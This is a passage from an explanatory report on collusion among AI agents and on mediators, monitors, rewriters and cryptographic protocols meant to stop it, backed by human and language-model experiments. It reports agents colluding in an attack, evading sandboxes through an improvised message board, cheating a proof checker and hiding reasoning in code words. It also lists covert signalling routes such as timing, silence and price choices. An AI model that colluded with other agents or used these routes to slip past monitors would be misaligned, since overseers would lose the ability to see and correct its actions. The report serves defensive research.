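The operator of a marketplace or messaging platform can read whatever passes through it, so the operator could run a transcript judge or Ghanem's tests on agents from many companies. The operator cannot read the agents' private notes or conversations they hold elsewhere.

Only those who run a model can read its activations. Rose and colleagues list four such groups: companies that run their own teams of agents, evaluators with access before release, users of open-weight models, and providers that monitor their own models. A seller could probe its own pricing agent but not its rival's. If the two agents use different models, J-PACT can't compare them even with full access to both.

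If one provider ran both sellers' agents, it could read the activations of each. It would then know both firms' confidential plans, the same position that made RealPage a risk. When agents have different owners and run on different providers, there may be no monitor that can read both their messages and their activations.

OpenAI ran all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so it could in principle have read their activations, but that access alone would not have been enough to detect the collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi suggest J-PACT for incidents like this one. However, the 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per pair could produce thousands of false alarms. J-PACT also works by finding what two agents share that the others do not, which may be difficult here because about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

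## What a mediator between agents can and cannot prevent in theory

A mediator handles each message before delivery, so it can stop some collusion that a monitor could only report. By the time a monitor raises an alarm, the receiving agent may already have acted on the message. How much collusion a mediator stops depends on what it is allowed to do to the messages and whether the agents can communicate without it.

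### From relaying messages to acting for the agents

Mediators differ in how much control they have. The table starts with the design that has the least.

| Design | What the mediator sees | What it alters | Who has to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay and log | Every message, its sender and its time | Nothing, though it may delay delivery | The agents' owners, to keep their plans confidential, and auditors, to keep a full log |
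| Filter | Every message | Blocks some messages or parts of them | The owners, to let legitimate messages through |
| Fixed format | Whether each field holds an allowed value | Rejects everything else | Almost nobody, if the rules are public and simple |
| Rewriting | Every message | The wording | Senders and receivers, to preserve the meaning |
| Replacement | Messages, the task's records or both | Chooses the whole message | Receivers, to tell them what they need to know |
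| Acting for the agents | Which agents have delegated to it, and whatever it needs to decide | The agents' actions | The owners, and anyone its decisions could harm |

The designs near the top are the easiest to add to an existing system. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging the time and route of every message, its content, and the agents' actions and use of shared memory. An overseer agent with no stake in the task would read the log and could slow messages or call in a person. They also suggest a fixed message format that covers only what the task needs.

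Regulators have filtered messages between human firms in a similar way. In 2016 the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling price rises through public announcements. Idowu and colleagues note that the Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price plans but did not fine them.

Rewriting messages is meant to remove signals hidden in their wording. American postal censors rephrased telegrams for this reason during the Second World War. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The signal had apparently depended on the exact word, and the reply revealed that the telegram was coded.

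A mediator can prevent more by replacing the agents' messages with its own. If two agents need to agree on a delivery time, the mediator can read both calendars and send each agent a time, so neither reads anything the other wrote.

Idowu and colleagues also propose delaying what agents learn about each other's actions, which makes it harder to punish cheating. In theory, delay alone does little against patient sellers. In the two-seller Cournot market, collusion was stable at a discount factor δ of about 0.53 or more. If the rival reacts d rounds after the cheating starts, the condition becomes

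δ^d ≥ 0.53

With a ten-round delay, the threshold rises to 0.94. Sellers that reset their quantities daily and discount at 5 per cent a year would still collude unless the delay exceeded 13 years. The mediator would also have to hide the market price, which drops as soon as anyone cheats. Publishing only combined figures could work better with three or more sellers, because a seller might never find out who had cheated.

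All these designs require someone with the power to make agents use the mediator. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that governs every agent can impose a mediator. Companies that share a platform have to agree on one, although their interests may conflict. On the open internet, no central authority can require one. Even an organisation that governs every agent can miss a way for them to communicate, as OpenAI did when its agents left messages in a service meant for software packages.

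### Counting the bits that remain

If messages have a fixed format, a designer can calculate the most information they can carry. A field with k allowed values carries at most log₂(k) bits, where one bit can answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose suppliers' agents may tell each other only whether their stock is empty, low, medium or high. Each message then carries at most 2 bits, and 60 rounds of one message each carry at most 120 bits. A single 200-character free-text message, using only lower-case letters and spaces, could carry up to 951 bits.

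The format therefore removes most of the capacity, but a cartel of four suppliers needs only 2 bits to name the winner of a contract. The limit also covers only the contents of the field. An agent that may stay silent has five options instead of four, which gives it 2.3 bits a round. If it can also choose in which of ten seconds to send the message, the timing can add another 3.3 bits. A mediator can close both routes by delivering messages at fixed times and filling in a default value when an agent sends nothing.

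The mediator could also add noise. Suppose it replaces half of the reported stock levels with levels picked at random. The receiver then sees the sender's reported level 62.5 per cent of the time, and the capacity falls to about 0.45 bits a message, or 27 bits over the 60 rounds. But honest agents would have the wrong stock level more than a third of the time. If the mediator can check the field against warehouse records, it can do better by letting only the true value through. The sender then can't choose the value, so the field carries no hidden information unless the sender can change the actual stock.

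A mediator that handles only messages cannot stop agents from signalling through public actions such as setting prices, which buyers need to see. A seller that picks its price from a grid of 100 can pass its rivals up to 6.6 bits each round, or nearly 400 over 60 rounds, without sending a message. In practice it would pass less, because an unusual price would lose it sales. The marketplace could allow only ten prices, which would halve the limit to 3.3 bits per round, but sellers would then find it harder to undercut each other by small amounts.

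The number of bits is also a poor guide to the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that agents with shared background knowledge can save a narrow channel for the most damaging fact, such as whether somebody is likely to default on a loan. A limit on information supports a limit on harm only under at least one of three conditions:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
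- The agents have no shared understanding of which harmful fact a signal refers to.
- The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

Capable agents will often fail to meet the first two conditions, and the third can be very strict. Learning whether a person has a disease that affects 1 per cent of the population provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. Two sellers who already have a plan to raise prices may only need to send the word "now" to start it.

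### Protocols that add no hidden channel

Cryptographers have studied whether a protocol can completely rule out hidden messages. In the 1980s Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with two prisoners who plan an escape while a warden reads every letter between them. The prisoners accept this because they expect to hide their plan in letters that look harmless. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a subliminal channel. Senders with enough freedom in what they write can hide messages that an observer cannot detect.

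*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) tries to prevent hidden messages rather than detect them. It considers games such as poker played without a trusted dealer, where the players' computers exchange encrypted messages to deal the cards and keep them secret. This requires randomness, but a player can easily hide information about their hand in a message that looks random.

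The solution was to generate all the randomness before the game starts, when the players have no hands to reveal. After that, each player has exactly one valid message for each move it could make, and honest players stop the game if they receive anything else. In the counting argument, k is 1 once a player has chosen its move, so the message carries no extra bits.

The protocol gives cheating players no way to communicate beyond what the game itself allows. This guarantee requires a game with a finite number of players and stages, in which everyone sees every move. The players also need sealed envelopes, or some other physically private channel, during the set-up. Lepinski and colleagues prove that none of these requirements can simply be dropped. For example, no such protocol exists for poker if players reveal only how many cards they are swapping, not which ones.

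The guarantee does not cover winks, coughs or the timing of messages. Players can also agree on a strategy beforehand and share what they learned afterwards, and their moves can still carry information. Sellers' moves include their prices, so sellers could still use prices to signal to each other even under a perfect protocol of this kind.

### Adding randomness instead of removing it

Physical envelopes are of little use to programs that communicate over a network. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) proposes a digital alternative in which all messages pass through a mediator that adds randomness to remove any hidden signal.

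As a simplified example, suppose every two-digit number ending in 3 means "three". A sender could pass a secret signal by choosing between 13 and 83. If the mediator replaces the number with a random two-digit number ending in 3, it removes the signal without changing the meaning. Cryptographers call this re-randomising the message.

If the mediator is honest, colluders can achieve no more together than they could if each talked separately to a trusted referee. If it is corrupt, colluders can use it to talk freely, but it still cannot read the honest parties' secrets or falsify a result. It can, however, prevent some parties from getting a result. The parties therefore rely on the mediator mainly to prevent collusion. A hub such as RealPage, by contrast, received its clients' private data to advise them.

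That first paper covered two basic tasks, each with two parties. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, extended the approach to any computation with any number of parties. Each party computes its next message jointly with the mediator. The other parties receive the message only in a sealed digital form that they cannot read, but they can still continue the computation.

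The later protocol also reduces a leak. In the first protocol, a party could signal by choosing the round in which it quit, which passes about log₂(r) bits in a protocol of r rounds, or 5.9 bits for 60 rounds. In the later one, the mediator fills in for any party that quits, and the others learn only at the end that somebody quit, without learning who or when, so at most one bit gets through.

Both versions require the parties to have a reliable way to know one another's public keys, which they use to check who wrote a message. Otherwise, a corrupt mediator could split honest parties into groups that each unknowingly run a separate computation. The parties must also have no other way to communicate. Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe an auction that nearly met this condition, held by Maccabi, an Israeli health organisation. The insurance companies bid from separate rooms after a search for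 phones, and an auctioneer carried the results and bids between them. AI agents that can browse the web are much harder to isolate.

These protocols also depend on an exact distinction between a message's meaning and its form, which encryption can provide but ordinary language does not. If a seller writes that it is worried about the cost of copper, a mediator can rephrase the sentence, but it will still mention copper. The sellers may have agreed that any mention of copper means "raise the price". To remove that signal, the mediator has to decide whether copper is relevant, which means the mediator is choosing part of the message.

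### Designing a system in which collusion fails

Restricting messages is only one way to make collusion harder. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler considers how people could use highly capable AI systems that they do not trust. Some systems would answer questions or propose plans, and others would check those answers and plans for errors and deception. A common objection is that the systems would collude to deceive their users.

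According to Drexler, collusion is more likely to succeed when the agents are few and similar, any two of them can communicate freely, and they make repeated decisions that the others can observe. It also helps if the group can succeed without everyone's participation and if the agents all know that these conditions hold. A designer can reverse each condition, for example by using many different systems, giving them opposing tasks and limiting who can talk to whom. Drexler argues that good engineering favours most of these choices anyway, because varied critics catch more mistakes and a fixed model that handles each problem without memory of the last one gives more stable results.

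Critics respond that AI systems much more capable than their designers would find a way to cooperate if all of them stood to gain. They might not even need messages if each could predict how the others reason. Giving the systems different goals might not help, because two systems can usually both gain by cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites. Drexler replies that dismissing the approach requires something closer to a proof than a general appeal to how clever the systems are. He also objects to treating every capable system as a mind with its own goals, since many could simply perform tasks.

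The evidence from current agents fits some of Drexler's conditions better than others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so large numbers alone do not prevent collusion. But nearly all of those agents ran on the same model, they shared a message board, and the attack did not need everyone to join. In the game where agents checked each other's work, deleting their memory ended the rule-breaking, which supports his preference for systems without a long history together.

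Drexler also expects that a single critic could disrupt a collusive group. At DeepMind, 24 agents refused to use a flaw in the proof checker and objected to it, but the cheating continued because nobody acted on their complaints. A critic is useful only if someone responds to its reports. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may stop agents from reporting collusion as well as from planning it.

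A company that builds its own team of agents can adopt most of Drexler's conditions. A marketplace operator can adopt fewer of them, because the same sellers meet every day, buyers need to see prices, and the operator usually does not choose which models the sellers use.

### How a mediator can hold a cartel together

In game theory, a mediator acts for any player that chooses to delegate to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied when players would delegate, and *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 2 each if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 7 and the other loses 5. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn nothing.

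A mediator with a publicly known rule can be added to this game. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting alone, and it earns 2 instead of 0 when the other player also delegates. When everyone delegates and nobody would gain by withdrawing, the result is a mediated equilibrium. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff this way in symmetric games, where all players face the same choices and payoffs.

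The same commitment could sustain a cartel. Suppose a mediator sets output at 22.5 units for each of two Cournot sellers if both delegate to it, but at 30 units for a seller that delegates alone. A seller that refuses to delegate faces a rival producing 30 units and can earn at most 900, compared with 1,012.5 if it joins, so neither gains by withdrawing, even if they meet only once. Without the mediator, the cartel could hold only if they met repeatedly.

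Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the agents it served. When they rewarded it only for increasing the agents' total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because its choices did not suit them or because they could exploit those that had delegated. The researchers then added constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent. The mediator, which they describe as benevolent, is rewarded only for the payoffs of agents that delegate to it. If those agents were sellers, a mediator trained this way would receive a higher reward for raising prices, and the loss to buyers would not affect that reward.

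Language models can also use mediators to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models, one of them a non-reasoning version of another, in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average score was 0.07 without help, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 with a mediator, and 0.80 with contracts that let players pay one another.

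The models designed the mediators themselves. Each player proposed one, and the group voted on which to use. The mediated score ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. It rose to 1.00 in a simulated population where users switched to the more successful models.

These games had no buyers for the players to harm, so they do not show how readily the models would design a price-fixing mediator. But Tewolde and colleagues also prove that, in a much wider set of games, a suitable mediator can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to a one-shot equilibrium. They do not apply the theorem to cartels, but sellers that choose from a finite list of quantities including 22.5 and 30 would meet its conditions. Like the folk theorem, the result shows only that collusion can be stable. The competitive outcome also remains an equilibrium, because a seller gains nothing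 by being the only one to delegate.

A mediator can help a cartel even if it only passes on messages. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) examines sellers that cannot see one another's prices or sales. A seller whose sales drop cannot tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price or demand has fallen. The sellers' sales tend to rise and fall together when everyone charges the agreed price, but less so when one of them secretly cuts its price. If the sellers report their sales to each other, they can notice the mismatch. A cheat has trouble hiding the price cut with a false report, because its own sales no longer tell it much about what its rivals sold.

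Awaya and Krishna show that, under certain conditions, sellers can earn close to the monopoly profit if they communicate but must earn less if they don't. A mediator would make this kind of cartel easier to run if it verified each seller's sales figures before passing them on, and harder if it withheld them. The effect should be smaller where prices are already public, as in most experiments with AI sellers, because rivals can see a price cut without anyone reporting it.

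## Tests of restricted, rewritten and mediated communication

Economists have often tested how human sellers behave when they gain or lose the ability to talk to each other. These experiments are a useful baseline for judging a mediator, because the experimenter controls the channel completely and can read everything the sellers say. Fewer researchers have restricted the messages of AI agents, and most of those who did measured something other than prices.

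### Human sellers with chat on and off

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) put 168 students into markets with two, four, six or eight sellers. The sellers' products were identical and cost nothing to make. In each period, every seller chose a price from 0 to 100, and all 300 buyers bought from whoever charged the least. Competition should push the lowest price down to 0 or 1. In most markets, the sellers played 29 periods without communicating, then 24 in which they could chat for a minute before choosing a price.

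| Sellers | Average price, chat off | Average price, chat on | Chance that a price below 99 rose to 100 in the next chat period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 1% |

Chat raised the price in all 24 of these markets. The increase was largest with four sellers, because pairs of sellers already kept the price about halfway to the maximum without talking. In theory, eight sellers should not have been able to collude even with chat, because they would need a discount factor of at least 7/8 (0.875) in this market, and the probability that the game continued after each period from period 20 onward was 5/6 (0.83).

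The last column is relevant to whether messages help restore a cartel after it breaks down, a question on which the evidence from AI agents is anecdotal. Markets with a price below 99 seldom reached 100 in the next period, although the sellers could discuss the problem every time. Chat seems to have helped sellers maintain a high price more than return to one.

The results also depended on whether chat came first. Six more four-seller markets started with chat and then had it removed. Their average price fell from 89.0 to 67.0, still far above the 6.0 of sellers who had never talked. A control group that stayed silent throughout averaged 5.7 in the second half, so practice does not explain the difference. Prices drifted down after the chat ended, and six markets is a small sample, but a mediator may have little immediate effect if the operator installs it after the sellers have reached an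 understanding. Operators of AI agents can at least wipe the agents' memories, which ended the rule-breaking in Cahyono's experiment once the reward had stopped.

People and language models may differ in how much they need to communicate to collude. In the students' market, competitive profit is about zero and the monopoly price is 100, so the profit gain index is the average price divided by 100. Four students scored 0.06 without chat and 0.81 with it. Without messages, Lee's four Claude sellers scored 0.79 and his four DeepSeek sellers scored 0.24. The markets are not directly comparable, because Lee's sellers offered slightly different products and a seller that undercut the others did not win every customer. Still, preventing some models from exchanging messages may not reduce collusion much.

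*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) similarly argues that firms run by people have less reason to form a cartel if they already coordinate profitably without talking. A ban on talking would therefore affect those firms least.

### Announcing a number

A mediator could let agents exchange only numbers. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, tested this restriction on students acting as sellers. Each seller could announce one non-binding price before setting its actual price. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the sellers' combined profit was highest at 102.

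With three sellers, prices in the later periods averaged 57.7, close to the 56.3 for sellers who could not communicate. Announcements also failed to produce coordinated high prices with four sellers, whereas free chat produced them in every type of market where the researchers tried it.

Pairs of sellers with identical costs made more use of the announcements. They charged the same price, above the competitive level, in 13.0 of the 40 periods on average, compared with 5.3 without announcements. Four of the twelve pairs earned higher and steadier profits than any silent pair. When the two sellers' costs differed, announcements raised the average price, but the sellers showed little sign of coordinating.

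Harrington and colleagues suggest that three sellers failed to collude because they were uncertain about one another. With two sellers, the one that announces a high price has to convince only its rival, but with three, the second seller may believe the announcement and still doubt that the third does. The limit on how much the sellers could communicate does not explain the failure, since one announced price is enough to name a target.

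AI agents that run on the same model might overcome this doubt more easily than students, because each could predict how the others would read the number. The experiment did not test this, so its result is encouraging for a marketplace with several unrelated sellers, but less so for one where a single model runs most of them.

The type of information matters as well as the format. *Communication And Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) compared hard information, which in economics usually means facts others can verify, with soft information, which others cannot verify. In the study's quantity-setting markets, soft information raised prices substantially, while hard information raised them only slightly. This favours a mediator that passes on verified facts and blocks promises. However, verified sales figures could still help sellers collude when they cannot see one another's prices,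 as Awaya and Krishna's theory predicts.

None of these experiments can show what legitimate work the restrictions would cost, because the students had no use for messages except to coordinate.

### What a rewriter changes

A rewriting mediator lets agents keep talking but changes their words. To test whether it works, a researcher needs a way to measure how much hidden information remains. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure it by how useful a message is to different readers. A reader's gain is how much better it does on a chosen task with the message than without it. The hidden information is then

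gap = receiver's gain − monitor's gain

The monitor should be about as capable as the receiver but lack the code. If the receiver extracts more information from the message than the monitor does, the message probably contains something only the receiver can decode.

In one experiment, a model learned to reason about a series of coin flips in code words, such as "Sun" for heads. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A monitor that knew some of the code words gained 37 points, a gap of 15 points, or 29 per cent of the model's gain. A monitor that knew none of them gained only about 4 points, a gap of 92 per cent.

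A rewriter can narrow the gap by making the message clearer to the monitor or less useful to the receiver. In this example, it could translate the code words so that the monitor also gains 52 points, or remove them so that the receiver gains no more than the monitor's 4. Either change eliminates the gap, but only removing the code words keeps the information from the receiver, and doing so may also remove something the receiver needs for its job.

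Anwar and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed, which pushed it towards translating the reasoning. The trained model nearly eliminated the gap by helping the monitor, while the receiver kept its gain. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers did not have this effect.

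This is a good result for monitoring, but it would not by itself stop a cartel. If two sellers agreed on a price in coded language, a translating mediator would make their agreement readable but still deliver it. Someone would still have to block the message or act on the record.

The test also involved one model reading its own reasoning, rather than two agents with an incentive to evade the rewriter. The measure requires a copy of the receiver that knows the code and can respond to the message without doing real harm. An operator that runs both agents could make such a copy, but a marketplace usually could not.

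The researcher must also choose the right task. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone, a monitor could still use the reasoning to solve maths problems about as well as the receiver, but it did much worse at spotting remarks about being under evaluation. Similarly, a monitor reading suppliers' messages might predict stock levels as well as the receiver but be much worse at predicting who will win the next contract.

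A message with a gap of zero can still be harmful. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. An untrained monitor could predict the loan decisions from the summaries as accurately as the model could, so the summaries contained no hidden information, but they were still biased.

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that established pairs of agents recovered a withheld fact 98.8 per cent of the time, and 45 per cent of the time when their messages were rewritten. However, three pairs whose messages went through the rewriter from the start still recovered it 75 to 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Some rewrites also changed facts in the messages. An operator should therefore test a rewriter on agents that have had time to adapt to it,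 and check that their ordinary work is still accurate.

### Filtering by recipient

A mediator can also decide who may receive each piece of information. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied groups of agents that passed on confidential information during ordinary work. They ran 485 business, financial, medical and legal scenarios in six network shapes of two to ten agents. Some networks had a central coordinator, some let every agent contact every other, and one was a hierarchy.

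The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent, but the recipients changed. In a seven-agent network with a central coordinator, the information reached an agent outside the original pair in 34 to 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 43 to 48 per cent when every agent could contact every other and 50 to 52 per cent in the hierarchy. This ranking depended on the software that connected the agents. With a different framework, the information reached fewer new agents in the hierarchy than in the open networks.

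The researchers then built a filter that looks for protected information, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it, and disguises or removes it if not. The filter cut the share of protected items that reached an unauthorised recipient from 96.7 to 29.25 per cent. Removing every item the filter's detector found, whoever the recipient was, cut the share to 28.3 per cent.

The main advantage of checking the recipient should be that authorised agents still get what they need. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that their filter preserved 94.1 per cent of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5 per cent for blanket removal. The test included only 303 authorised disclosures, from ten scenarios. The measure is also hard to interpret, because they report a value of 0 per cent with no filter, although an unfiltered system would deliver every authorised message. The filter probably does less damage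 than blanket removal, but these figures are weak evidence of how much less.

The researchers also tested a rule that blocked information if its recipient could pass it on to someone unauthorised. In a small preliminary test, it blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures. Most agents in a connected network can reach one another, directly or through other agents, so a mediator that blocks every possible leak would stop most of the agents' work.

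These experiments measured leakage, not collusion. The agents disclosed information in the course of their jobs and had no reason to hide it, and the main measurements exclude recipients that work together. A colluding agent would try to evade the detector, which missed many items even when agents were not trying to evade it. Detection failures accounted for 95.5 per cent of what got through. The filter did worst on information whose sensitivity depends on context, such as an internal strategy. This category would also include a plan to raise prices, and 55.7 per cent of the items tested in it still reached the wrong recipient.

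### Putting a hub between the agents

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a central agent makes a team safer when a malicious user asks the team for something harmful. The researchers gave the same requests to a single agent and to teams of specialists that communicated through a hub, along a chain, or directly with one another. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

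| Layout | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Hub | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Direct contact | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The hub was the riskiest layout for browser tasks but the safest of the three team layouts for coding and desktop tasks. It was also the riskiest for Qwen3-VL in the browser, at 37 per cent compared with 20 to 21 per cent for the other team layouts. GPT-5.4 was much safer and completed none of the harmful coding tasks in any layout.

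Hagag and colleagues think the hub did badly in the browser because it divided each request into steps that looked harmless. A specialist told to click a button could not see what the click was for. A hub that passed each task to a single agent completed only 5 per cent of the harmful ones, so dividing the work seems to have mattered more than having a hub.

Agents in direct contact completed 81.0 per cent of legitimate browser tasks, compared with 97.6 per cent for agents using the hub. When the agents in direct contact were given a shared memory, they matched the hub's 97.6 per cent, while harmful completions rose only from 7 to 8 per cent.

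This study measured harmful task completion, not collusion. Its hubs were meant to complete the task, not to check messages, so the results are not evidence against a mediator built for safety. They show a danger in limiting what each agent can see. The DeepMind agents that objected to cheating were able to because the fake proofs were in a library that everyone could read.

### The tests side by side

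The table compares these tests with the silent language-model sellers, the game in which agents approve each other's work through short messages, and the supposedly isolated agents of July 2026.

| Test | Restriction | What fell | What took its place | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sellers, Fonseca and Normann | No chat | Average price among four sellers, from 81 to 6 | Silent coordination between pairs, and among sellers who had talked before | Not measured |
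| Human sellers, Harrington and colleagues | One announced price | Collusion among three or more sellers | Matching prices in some pairs | Not measured |
| Silent language-model sellers | No messages | Unknown, as no version allowed messages | High prices reached by watching rivals | Not measured |
| Short-message game | 200 characters per message | Delivery of complete evidence | Approval without the evidence | Reliable review |
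| Isolated agents, July 2026 | Sandboxes meant to prevent contact | No lasting drop in contact | Message boards in a service for software packages | Not measured |
| Coin-flip reasoning, Anwar and colleagues | A trained rewriter | The monitor's disadvantage, almost to zero | Not tested with agents that adapt | Little, as the receiver kept its gain |
| Withheld fact, Dineen and colleagues | Rewriting | Recovery by established pairs, from 98.8% to 45% | New pairs that learned despite the rewriting | Some facts changed |
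| Confidential data, Ogundoyin and Ikram | Filtering by recipient | Leakage, from 96.7% to 29.25% | Items that the detector missed | About 6% of authorised disclosures, on a doubtful measure |
| Browser teams, Hagag and colleagues | A hub instead of direct contact | Nothing, as harmful completion rose from 7% to 31% | Harmful tasks split into innocent steps | None, as success on ordinary tasks rose |

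The drop in prices among human sellers is the only clear reduction in market collusion in the table. The other reductions concern hidden or confidential information, which agents can pass on to collude or for other reasons.

### The case for a mediator

The human experiments are the strongest evidence that removing communication can reduce collusion. Groups of four or more students could hardly collude without communicating, and a mediator that allowed only price announcements would have kept three or four sellers near the competitive level. A mediator should therefore be most useful when several sellers have no shared history and cannot already coordinate by watching prices.

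A mediator also creates a record of the agents' communication. A complete log outside the agents' control would have given investigators of the July incident more reliable evidence. Someone with the authority to act on the log would still need to read it.

Delaying messages gives that reader time to act. It can keep a harmful request from reaching hundreds of agents before anyone reads it, but it will not stop patient sellers from punishing one another. The operator could delay only unusual messages so that ordinary work isn't slowed.

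A mediator can also help honest agents. In the short-message game, for example, it could deliver the complete evidence and confirm that it arrived before counting an approval. This is easier to justify than rewriting messages, because the mediator can check whether the evidence arrived without guessing what a message means.

A mediator may also make explicit deals more expensive to arrange, but the evidence for this approach is less favourable. Harrington and colleagues cite several experiments in which costly communication tended to raise prices. Fonseca and Normann describe one of them, in which pairs of sellers colluded more stably when communication was costly. Perhaps sellers take a costly message more seriously, or reopen a settled deal less often. Charging agents for messages could therefore reduce the number of agreements but make each one last longer.

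### The case against a mediator

The main objection to mediation is that price-setting agents may not need messages to collude. If two sellers already coordinate through their prices, a mediator could remove all collusion from their messages without changing what buyers pay.

It could even make the conduct harder to prosecute, because messages are the best evidence of an agreement. If sellers replace an explicit deal with silent coordination at a similar price, buyers gain little and the authority loses that evidence. This matters less for agents that review code or run tests, because their operator can act without proving an agreement.

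Agents may also move to a channel that nobody is watching, as OpenAI's agents did. Blocking an approved channel while leaving improvised ones open could reduce the operator's ability to monitor the agents more than it reduces their coordination.

A mediator that filters messages by recipient has to read confidential material from every side, which creates the same danger as a hub like RealPage.

There is a stronger case for logging and for checking that evidence has arrived than for general rewriting. Logging and checking can work alongside the existing channel and don't require the mediator to recognise a code. Fixed formats are worth trying where agents need to exchange only a few facts.

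### The market test that is missing

No published experiment appears to have sent sellers' messages through a mediator that rewrites or replaces them and then measured the prices buyers pay. Agrawal and colleagues' double auction comes closest, but its overseer combined monitoring with threats and message limits and did not rewrite any messages.

A better experiment would test the same models in the same market under five conditions: an open channel, no channel, a channel with a log that nobody acts on, a fixed message format, and a rewriter. The agents would need a legitimate reason to talk, such as arranging shared deliveries, so that researchers could measure failed deliveries as well as prices. Buyers should be able to refuse bad offers, since sellers in the double auction seem to have asked higher prices and sold less when they could talk.

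The timing of the restriction would matter too. The students kept much of their price increase after losing chat, whereas rewriting messages disrupted established pairs of agents more than pairs whose messages were rewritten from the start. The researchers should therefore introduce the mediator at the beginning of some runs and halfway through others, and continue both long enough that the sellers could find another way to coordinate.
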